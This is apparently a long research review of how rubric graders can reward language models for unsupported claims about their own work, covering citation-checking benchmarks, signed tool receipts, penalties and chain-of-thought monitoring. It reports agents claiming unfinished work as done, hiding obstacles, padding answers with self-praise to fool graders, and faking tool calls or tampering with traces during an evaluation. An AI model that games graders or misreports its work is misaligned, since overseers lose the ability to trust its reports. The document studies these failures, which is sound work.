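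People can also miss such inventions when they don't check the trace. Three annotators judged answers against short task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Across 85 answers, their majority verdict differed 18 times from that of a script that checked the tool calls and their results. Gurram recomputed the correct tool outputs, which supported the script in 16 of the 18 cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

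The same script accepted 5.6% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers in ordinary runs, while a panel of three language models that compared answers with the descriptions accepted 29.4%. This resembles how rubric graders credit a plausible answer, but here a script could show that the work behind it was missing.

### What developers report about their own models

System cards are developers' reports on the tests they ran on a new model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In one incident from the company's internal traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote into a research draft that an equation had been computed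 and verified.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's next flagship model, has separate tests for deception in coding and for honesty when a search tool is broken. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, includes a test called "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's summary of the alignment results, according to which both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

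That resembles the silent reports in OverclaimBench more than the explicit false claims. It also suggests that better models don't necessarily report more honestly. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues likewise found no sign that more capable models misled less often when a review was incomplete.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment. This figure is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions, so it can't be compared with the 80.4% from OverclaimBench.

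### Possible causes in training

Smyth and colleagues tested finished models and didn't examine the rewards used to train them, so they can't say what caused the false claims or whether rubric grading contributed. They suggest two explanations.

In one scenario, graders couldn't distinguish finished work from a convincing report of finished work. An agent that admitted a gap might have received a lower reward than one that hid it, and training would have reinforced hiding it. In the other, the training tasks were short enough that agents nearly always did the work they reported. The reward would have been accurate, but the model would never have learned the difference between finishing a task and reporting it finished. The problem would appear only later, on long tasks where finishing takes much more effort than claiming to have finished.

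Some support for the first explanation comes from o3, an earlier OpenAI model that made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed those claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The change may still have helped, since there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. A long review that an agent could finish also differs from an impossible task.

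If graders begin to read traces, agents may also learn to falsify them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some expected the scorer to inspect their traces and tested ways to tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A trace is therefore reliable evidence only if the agent can't write to it, for instance because the harness issues a signed receipt for each tool call.

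## Research answers that say their sources were verified

A research agent searches the web and writes a report with links to its sources. If the report ends with "all sources verified", that could mean any of four checks, some much harder than others.

| Check | How to make it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens | A script requests the page | The page may be about something else |
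| The source is relevant | A grader reads the sentence and the page | The page may contradict the sentence |
| The source supports the sentence | A grader compares every detail | The model may never have opened the page |
| The model opened the source before writing | Someone looks in the trace | The model may have misread the page |

The first check matters because models sometimes invent links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that don't exist from sources that don't support the claim, and notes that earlier benchmarks for research agents didn't test whether the sources existed.

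A working link is weak evidence that a citation passes the other checks, though. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 proprietary models, 94–100% of citations had working links and 81–96% led to relevant pages, but only 39–77% supported the sentence they were cited for. The support figures may be too low. The program that paired sentences with links assigned each link to all the uncited sentences before it, although the model may have meant it for only one of them. The grader that then decided whether the page supported each sentence may also have rejected good citations, as graders often do.

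### Eight graders as citation verifiers

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, measured how well graders judge relevance and support. They prepared one long report with 624 pairs of claims and citations, covering 25 topics from calculus to beekeeping, and altered about 60% of the cited claims. Some alterations changed a date or reversed cause and effect, and others pointed the link to an off-topic page.

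One altered claim is that the Taylor series is "a finite sum of terms," and its citation links to an online calculus textbook. The link opens and the textbook covers Taylor series, so the citation passes the first two checks. It fails the third because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

A script passed every link whose page returned the standard success code, and 98.4% did. According to the benchmark's labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant but only 18.4% supported the claim. Eight graders then judged every pair of claim and source.

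| Grader | Relevance: F1 (95% interval) | Kappa | Support: F1 (95% interval) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 (0.89–0.93) | 0.636 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 (0.87–0.91) | 0.542 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 (0.84–0.89) | 0.551 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 0.701 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 (0.83–0.88) | 0.523 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.590 |
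| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 (0.79–0.85) | 0.461 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 (0.79–0.85) | 0.463 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 (0.71–0.78) | 0.343 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 (0.66–0.74) | 0.322 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.675 |

F1 is high when a grader passes most of the good citations and few bad ones. Kappa measures agreement with the labels beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

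On support, all eight intervals include the range from 0.68 to 0.72, so the benchmark can't rank the graders. The intervals are wide because only about 115 of the 624 citations supported their claims. The graders may still differ in quality, and a larger test might show this. Claude Opus 4.6 costs about 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B but had no clear advantage on support in this test.

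The F1 scores also overstate how well the graders judge relevance. Most of the sources were relevant, so a grader that passed every source without reading it would score about 0.88, higher than six of the eight graders. Measured by kappa, all eight agree with the labels more on support than on relevance. One likely reason is that the relevance prompt also covers whether the page supports the claim. A grader would therefore have some basis in its instructions for failing the calculus textbook on relevance because the book contradicts the claim.

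When the graders misjudged whether a citation supported its claim, they were usually too strict. They rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. They also rejected about 86% of even the most subtly altered claims, but not necessarily because they noticed the alterations. About 40% of the claims were unaltered and only 18.4% of the claim-citation pairs had support, so many unaltered claims must have lacked support too.

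GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as the strong grader in their training runs, was the strictest grader on support, at 47%. Leung and colleagues warn that a policy trained with such a grader might learn to hedge or cite less. They didn't train a policy themselves, and one might still discover which subtle errors these graders accept.

### What labels made by models can establish

A council of six models produced the labels, judging each pair independently. All six agreed on 870 of the 1,248 decisions about relevance and support. Unanimous decisions could still be wrong, since Zhou's panels often accepted the same wrong answers to maths problems. A human therefore reviewed every decision and settled the 378 disputed ones.

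On the disputed decisions, individual council models agreed with the human on 38–85% of the relevance labels and 43–67% of the support labels. Without the human, the labels would have been least reliable on the hardest cases. The unanimous labels are not fully independent human judgments, because the reviewer was checking decisions the models had already made and could have accepted a plausible mistake.

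Of the eight graders, GPT-5-mini scores highest on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 scores highest on support. Both were also on the council. On the disputed cases, GPT-5-mini still scores highest on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 0.672 on support, behind GPT-5.4-mini, which scores 0.780 and wasn't on the council. Being on the council may have helped Claude Opus 4.6 in the full ranking.

The label for the Taylor-series claim is easy to defend because anyone can open the textbook and find the word "infinite". The label doesn't establish that the textbook is right, or that the model that wrote the claim had read it. A grader could also reach the correct verdict from its own knowledge of calculus, without using the page. A true claim with a link to an unrelated page better tests whether the grader uses the source.

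### Real quotations that support only part of a claim

A model can make its citations easier to check by quoting the passage it relies on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 synthetic clinical questions. They gave the models sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A script checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, ignoring small formatting differences, and a grader decided whether it supported the whole claim.

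| Share of all claims | With a real quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Also counting support found elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation supports the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start. Of the 645 claims for which the model gave a real quotation, the quotation partly supported 399, as in this example, fully supported 244, and did not support the other two. A script that checked only whether the quotation was real, like the one used to regrade the science answers,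 would pass all 645.

The last column of the table gives the results after a model searched the guideline sections for the missing details. For Claude Opus 5, full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1% of claims, so its main fault was quoting too little rather than inventing advice. A grader that required the quotation to cover every detail would have denied credit for almost half of its claims even though the guidelines supported them. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to demand a quotation for every point, so a policy could probably learn to provide one.

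The support grader agreed closely with two human annotators on 70 cases, although both were among the paper's authors. The conditions were also favourable, because the guidelines contained the answers to the questions. Advice that a guideline fully supports can still be wrong, since the guideline may be out of date.

### Receipts for tool calls

A quotation doesn't show when or how the model obtained the text. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that keeps a signed record of each tool call. It works in four steps:

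1. The model requests a tool call, such as fetching a web page. The software around the model runs the tool.
2. The software creates a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output, such as names or prices. It also includes a hash of the input and of the output, a short code that changes if the text changes. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.
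3. The model gets the output and the receipt's ID, and writes its answer. It has to label the basis of each claim (for example, tool output, inference or an outside source) and name the receipt that supports it.
4. A program compares the claims with the receipts and marks how far the reader can trust them.

To test the system, Basu planted errors in 1,200 invented agent responses and left 600 others clean.

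| False claim | What exposes it | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a tool it never ran | The receipt doesn't exist | 94.2% |
| A search found nothing, although it did | The receipt records results | 91.3% |
| The tool returned a fact it didn't return | The receipt has a different fact | 89.1% |
| The tool returned a different number of results | The receipt has a different count | 87.6% |
| An inference came directly from the tool | The receipt doesn't contain it | 82.3% |
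| The agent used a web page it never fetched | There is no receipt for the page, or a new fetch fails to confirm it | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. Real agents may make subtler errors than the planted ones, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

The published design also has a gap. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula signs only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count or the key facts without invalidating the signature. The count and key facts could be recomputed from the original output if the software keeps a copy.

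Like any trace, receipts can confirm that an agent fetched each page, but not that it checked the page against the sentence that cites it. Basu also acknowledges that the system can miss a subtly misleading paraphrase of a page the agent did fetch.

### Checking the result and checking the process

A grader can check the result, by asking whether the source supports the sentence, or the process, by asking whether the model read the source. A citation can pass either check and fail the other.

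*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes that as its answer, and then cites a document containing the same fact. The citation is correct, but the answer didn't come from the document.

Research agents also cite many pages without opening them. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, according to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), though it may have seen relevant text from the others in its search results. Yet Luna's main conclusions were materially stronger than the cited evidence in only 23–32% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

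Citations can also become less reliable when a model does more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the sentence they were attached to fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Rewarding the number of searches or page visits could therefore encourage worse reports.

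Some benchmarks combine the two kinds of check. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests whether the information in an agent's finished document could have come from the pages it visited. When a task requires source links, it also checks that the linked pages are in the agent's browsing history.

Even a recorded visit doesn't show which page the model relied on. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited his biography. When the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, edits like this moved 9–15% of citations. Three versions of the model trained by reinforcement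 learning to search and answer correctly did no better. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage did contain the words.

When a sentence reports a fact from a named page, a grader usually only needs to check that the fact is on the page. If the cited page includes the warning that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, the reader has the evidence whether or not the model opened the page. The grader can give credit for that sentence and ignore the claim "sources verified".

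When a claim draws a conclusion from a whole body of evidence, a grader has to search the cited papers for evidence against the claim as well as for support. One report in the study by Singha Roy and colleagues favoured one method of generating images over another. A paper it cited reports that the first method did better in human evaluation, but a table in the same paper shows that method doing worse on a different test. A grader that looked only for support would pass the claim.

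No page could support a claim about the search itself, such as "I found no trials of this combination." A grader can assess it only from a record of what the agent searched for and what came back. Web pages also change, so a source that supported a sentence when the agent read it may not support it later. A hash of the fetched page can settle what the page said at the time, but only if someone has kept a copy to compare with it.

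## What happens when unsupported claims are penalised

When a grader has no page or record to compare with a claim, developers can still make the claim less rewarding. The mildest way is to give it no credit, as in Fan and Yoon's minimum-of-three score. Answer B ("I have checked for interactions") then scores the same as answer C, which doesn't mention interactions. But if the grader refuses credit only some of the time, the claim still raises the policy's average score, because a refused claim scores no lower than no claim. A penalty makes the refused claim score lower. Developers of at least two systems have put rules against self-praise into training, though they have published little evidence of how well the rules work.

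### Two criteria against self-evaluation

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow long lists of instructions. In one example, the model has to write an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party, with only five exclamation marks and a riddle that tells guests how to reply. The grader checks each instruction as a separate criterion, and the answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise.

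In early experiments, the policy added sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader into giving undeserved rewards. He et al. responded by training a better grader on verdicts from human experts. Its agreement with the experts (F1) rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a response without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires a complete response whose last sentence isn't cut off.

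He and colleagues report that the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. For their ablation, which removes the criteria, they give no counts of self-evaluations. They illustrate the difference with one pair of answers to a teacher who wanted number jokes for a kindergarten class. With the criteria, the policy wrote five jokes and nothing else. Without them, it followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, added a paragraph certifying its own answer, and repeated the whole set several times.

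The clean answer doesn't follow the request any better, though. The teacher wanted about half the jokes to involve fruit or vegetables, but all five do in the clean answer and four of five do in the other.

In the example for the better grader, the self-evaluation again disappeared but the answer still broke an instruction. With the original grader, the policy wrote "Total of 5 exclamation points used" and kept rewriting the dragon invitation. With the better grader, it wrote one invitation, which contains ten exclamation marks. Two examples can't show how often this happens. The policy's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but that gain comes from the whole training method.

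The all-or-nothing reward also limits how much the new criteria can deter unsupported claims. An honest answer that misses one criterion already gets 0, and a flagged answer can't get less. In the medication example, C would get 0 for leaving out the interaction. B would get 1 whenever the grader credited its claim and didn't flag it, so B could never do worse than C.

The criteria deter self-praise mainly in answers that would otherwise earn the full reward. Answer A, which warns about bleeding, could lose its whole reward if it included a paragraph about its own quality. This may be why the criteria seemed to work here. Before training, the model followed every instruction in about half of the benchmark's requests, so many training groups probably contained a successful answer without self-praise to reinforce.

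He and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for each criterion, which lowered the benchmark score from 58.1% to 53.6%. Partial credit would also weaken the deterrent. With eight ordinary criteria and the two new ones, a flagged answer would lose a tenth of the reward, the same amount it would gain from one undeserved credit. And B's five-word claim is hardly "very verbose", so the grader might not flag it.

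### Kimi K2's rule against justification

Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in July 2025, was trained with a stricter rule. For open-ended requests, the model compares its own answers in pairs against several rubrics, and the resulting ranking guides its training. Two rules in the rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment, such as "Good question!". The other forbids any sentence or clause that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request, though the answer may still describe its content.

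This rule covers a single clause as well as a long self-evaluation, even if what it says is true. "This response covers dosing and interactions in full" would break it. B's sentence is borderline because it reports a step but could also count as explaining how the answer met the request. The model can weigh most rules against its own judgement when it compares answers, so breaking one doesn't guarantee a lower rank.

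Kimi K2's developers warn that their rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. The rules discourage self-assessments, disclaimers and hedges such as "this may not be accurate", and the rubrics reward a single, decisive answer. The developers report no measurement of this possible side effect and no ablation of the rule against justification, so the rule's effect on unsupported claims is unknown.

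### How large the penalty must be

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how a penalty depends on detection. The criterion "checks for drug interactions" is worth 4 points. Suppose the grader flags 30% of unsupported claims, gives flagged claims no credit, and deducts $P$ points for each. It credits 80% of the claims it doesn't flag. On average, a claim then earns:

$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 4 - 0.3P = 2.24 - 0.3P$$

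Silence earns nothing on this criterion. Claiming is therefore worse than silence only if the penalty exceeds about 7.5 points, nearly twice what the criterion is worth. In general, if the grader flags a share $d$ of unsupported claims and credits a share $c$ of the rest, and the criterion is worth $w$ points, the penalty must satisfy:

$$P > \frac{(1-d)\,c\,w}{d}$$

The required penalty grows quickly as detection gets worse. The last column below assumes that the grader also wrongly flags 10% of true reports.

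| Unsupported claims flagged | Penalty needed (points) | Average cost of a true report (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 28.8 | 2.88 |
| 5% | 60.8 | 6.08 |

If the grader flags 10% of unsupported claims, the penalty has to be almost 30 points, while the whole medication rubric is worth only 10. If it flags only 5%, a response that reports a real check loses more points on average than the criterion is worth.

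A false-alarm rate of 10% is also optimistic for a text-only answer. "I have checked for interactions" reads the same whether or not the check happened, so a grader with only the text must flag true and false reports equally often. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, a true report would lose about 2.24 points on average, cancelling its expected credit. The grader can score true reports higher than false ones only if they come with something the false ones lack, such as the result of the check or a signed tool receipt.

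A lower limit on the reward can make even a huge penalty too small to discourage unsupported claims. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, the ordinary rubric reward can't fall below zero. B has 6 points for its dosing advice, so it can lose at most 6. It averages 9.2 points when the grader doesn't flag the claim and gets 0 when the grader does, for an overall average of 6.44. Leaving the claim out earns 6, so making it still raises the average score. The grader would have to flag more than about 35% of claims to make leaving them out the better choice, regardless of the nominal penalty.

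Penalising B also changes the advantages of the other answers in the group. When the grader refused B's claim without a penalty, C's advantage was −0.133. If the grader instead deducts 7.5 points from B and the reward has no lower limit, B's reward falls to about −0.15 and the group's average to 0.48. C still scores 0.6, so its advantage rises to about +0.12. Training now reinforces C, even though it leaves out a dangerous interaction, because B's penalty lowered the group's average below C's score.

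### Invented evidence, new shortcuts and silence

A penalty for bare claims could encourage the policy to invent something specific. Suppose the grader accepts an invented interaction half the time and never flags it, so the invention scores 2 points on average. Without flags or penalties, the bare claim scores more, at 3.2 points on average. With the 7.5-point penalty, the bare claim's average falls to about zero, so the invention scores more.

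The evidence that penalising unsupported claims leads models to invent evidence is indirect. When Rezaei and colleagues trained a model with an ordinary rubric grader, the share of false factual claims in its medical answers rose, but the grader did not penalise unsupported claims. The result shows that models can invent more under rubric training, but not whether a penalty makes invention increase faster. Neither He and colleagues nor Kimi K2's developers report testing whether their rules increased invented evidence.

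The policy could also move to a different shortcut. In the science experiments, outlines replaced claims when the researchers changed the teacher's instructions, though they did not penalise the claims. He et al. needed a criterion against cut-off answers as well as one against self-evaluation. When they removed both, the policy produced self-evaluations and overlong answers. They don't report removing one criterion at a time, so their results don't show whether blocking one shortcut pushed the policy towards the other.

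The policy could instead stop reporting what it did. In a medication answer, that may do no harm. If A adds "I have checked for interactions" to its warning and the grader wrongly flags the sentence 10% of the time, A loses 0.75 points on average, even if it keeps the credit for the warning. A would score higher by giving the warning alone, which would be just as useful to the person with the sore knee.

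Silence from a coding agent is more serious. Users can learn what still needs checking from an admission like Claude Opus 5's about its 113 unread proofs. Such an admission is both a self-assessment and a disclaimer, and Kimi K2's rules discourage both. The warning from Kimi K2's developers is the closest available evidence that penalties suppress honest reporting, but it is about confidence in general, and they didn't test whether the model stopped reporting real work.

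One remedy is to reward admissions as well as penalise unsupported claims. If "I have not checked for interactions" earned 1 point in the illustrative rubric, an unsupported claim would have to earn less than 1 point on average, rather than less than 0, to score worse than the admission. With 30% of such claims detected, the penalty needed would fall from about 7.5 points to 4.1. A correct warning would still earn 4 points, so if a wrong answer earned nothing, a policy with more than a one-in-four chance of naming the right interaction would score higher on average by trying. OpenAI uses a similar approach when it rewards models for admitting failure on impossible tasks.

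However, the reward for admissions needs its own check, because a policy could earn it by falsely denying work it had done or by attaching an admission to every answer. The grader could limit the second problem by giving no extra point when the answer already contains the warning.

### The dilemma over hidden reasoning

Better detection would allow a smaller penalty and reduce the harm to honest reports. One possible source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before their final answer. If a grader could read it, it might find that the policy behind B had worked through the interaction with warfarin, or that it had never considered warfarin. That would help the grader check claims about thinking, but checking a claim to have opened a source would still require a record of the tool calls.

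OpenAI aims to avoid grading this reasoning during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that models may learn to write misleading reasoning if the reward depends on it. In the medication example, the policy could write "Checking warfarin: done" in its reasoning without considering the interaction. The grader would then have the same problem as before, because the reasoning would contain an unsupported claim.

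Developers would also risk losing a useful way to monitor their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model whose reasoning includes a stated intention to cheat. A monitor can catch such a model more easily than a model that leaves the intention out. If training taught the model to write reasoning that scores well with a grader, monitors could miss far more serious behaviour than an unsupported claim about drug interactions.

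A company can accidentally expose a model's reasoning to graders even when it intends not to. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, this happened in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. But accidental exposure is a weak test of what would happen if developers deliberately rewarded a model for reasoning that supports its claims, because the pressure to fake that reasoning would be much more direct.

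Developers also cannot rely on telling graders to be suspicious of what they read. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested graders for web agents and found that warning them not to trust the agent's reasoning helped but was not enough.

Developers could instead keep the reasoning out of the reward and use it only to measure the problem. For a sample of answers, a separate monitor could compare the claims with the reasoning and estimate how often the training grader misses false claims or flags true ones. Developers could use those estimates to set a penalty, which the grader would apply based on the answer alone. This would put less pressure on the reasoning than grading it directly, although some pressure could return if developers kept adjusting the training until the monitor's results looked good.

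### Dropping criteria at random

Some methods are designed to reduce the reward from shortcuts without identifying them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, so meeting any one criterion doesn't always earn reward. Rewards within a group of answers stay comparable because they are based on the same remaining criteria. The method adds no calls to the grader.

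Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, regrade Qwen3-8B's answers on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the HealthBench-Hard score given by Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The next table gives averages over steps 400 to 600. A criterion counts as over-credited if GPT-4o-mini marked it as met and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. ResearchQA is a benchmark of research questions.

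| Qwen3-8B | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard: stronger grader's score | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| HealthBench-Hard: over-credited criteria | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA: stronger grader's score | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ResearchQA: over-credited criteria | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

The gain on ResearchQA was substantial, but dropout only slowed the decline. Between its peak and step 600, the score fell by 21.5 points without dropout, by 18.0 with about 30% of the criteria dropped, and by 16.4 with about 50% dropped. On the medical benchmark, the largest gain was 3.0 points, with Qwen3-4B, while Qwen3-1.7B gained nothing at the higher dropout rate.

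Over-crediting includes every kind of grading error, so these figures don't show whether unsupported claims became rarer. Dropout may also do little to reduce such claims. Yang and colleagues prove that, before division by the standard deviation, dropout changes only the scale of an answer's expected advantage. If a credited claim has a positive advantage on average, it still has one under dropout, though the advantage becomes noisier, especially for an answer that depends on one criterion.

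B's sentence about interactions depends on one criterion, so randomly dropping criteria should make it a less steady source of reward. But a lenient grader could count "This response meets every requirement" towards whichever criteria remain, so random dropping does little to discourage that sentence.

Rubrics can also contain several versions of one criterion. If three criteria all cover interactions and the method drops each independently with a probability of 50%, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested Block Dropout, which groups similar criteria and drops them together. At the same dropout rate, it raised the stronger grader's score further.

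### Making criteria hold together

ProRubric, the method from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, limits the reward a policy can get from shortcuts. It gives credit for a group of criteria only if a response meets all of them, so meeting some criteria can't make up for failing another in the same group. The group scores are still added together, however, so a policy can compensate for failing one group by meeting another.

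The edits to the untrained model's answers, described earlier, show the effect before any training. The table gives the change in reward, in points, under three ways of combining the criteria.

| Edit to the answer | Ordinary sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
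| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the smallest changes may be noise. The edit closest to B's sentence, naming only the topic, lowers the reward by 3.8 points under ProRubric. But naming an item without analysing it raises the reward by 2.2 points, so some empty additions are still rewarded.

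Grouping can also make an undeserved credit more valuable. Suppose the 4-point interactions criterion shares a group with two others worth 3 points each, and the grader credits B's claim 80% of the time. Under an ordinary sum, the claim adds 3.2 points on average. In the group, it earns all 10 points, but only if the answer also meets the other two criteria:

$$10 \times 0.8 \times p^2$$

Here $p$ is the chance of meeting each of the other two criteria, assuming they are independent. The claim adds 2 points on average if $p$ is 50%, and about 6.5 if $p$ is 90%, which is twice what it adds under the sum. Grouping therefore reduces a weak policy's incentive to collect isolated credits, but increases a strong policy's incentive to fake the last missing step. ProRubric's grader gives a single verdict for each group, so it may detect a missing step more easily than this calculation assumes.

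Training with ProRubric helped both models tested. On the physicians' criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with ordinary rubric training, a larger gain than Qwen3-4B's. These scores measure the quality of the medical answers and don't count claims.

### Training without a grader

Rezaei and colleagues' rubric-guided self-distillation removes the grader from training, so a claim can't earn undeserved credit. The method works much like the distillation in the science experiments, except that the teacher given the rubric is a frozen copy of the policy's starting model.

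On average, the results were about as good as those of GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

| Average gain over the untrained models (points) | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benchmarks | +5.9 | +6.1 |
| Science benchmarks | +4.5 | +4.9 |

The averages cover four models and two benchmarks in each field. Most of the figures come from single training runs, and Rezaei and colleagues treat differences of less than a point as ties. The reduction in grading is clearer than the difference in quality, since GRPO needed about 1.6 million grading calls for the science questions and self-distillation needed none. Grading can still be worthwhile with a better grader. On RubricHub's science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.9% after self-distillation and 39.2% after GRPO with the stronger gpt-oss-120b as grader.

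*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a separate comparison, reports much less favourable results for a version of self-distillation with the rubric in the teacher's prompt and a smaller generation budget. This method lowered the average score across seven benchmarks by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.4 points for Qwen3-8B, while ordinary rubric training raised both models' averages by more than 6 points. The smaller budget may explain part of the difference. The test also switched off Qwen3's usual reasoning, which Rezaei and colleagues left on.

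A policy trained without a grader can still learn claims such as "I have checked for interactions" from its teacher. A penalty can't prevent this, so developers would have to change the teacher's prompt or the wording of the criterion, for example by asking for the interaction itself.
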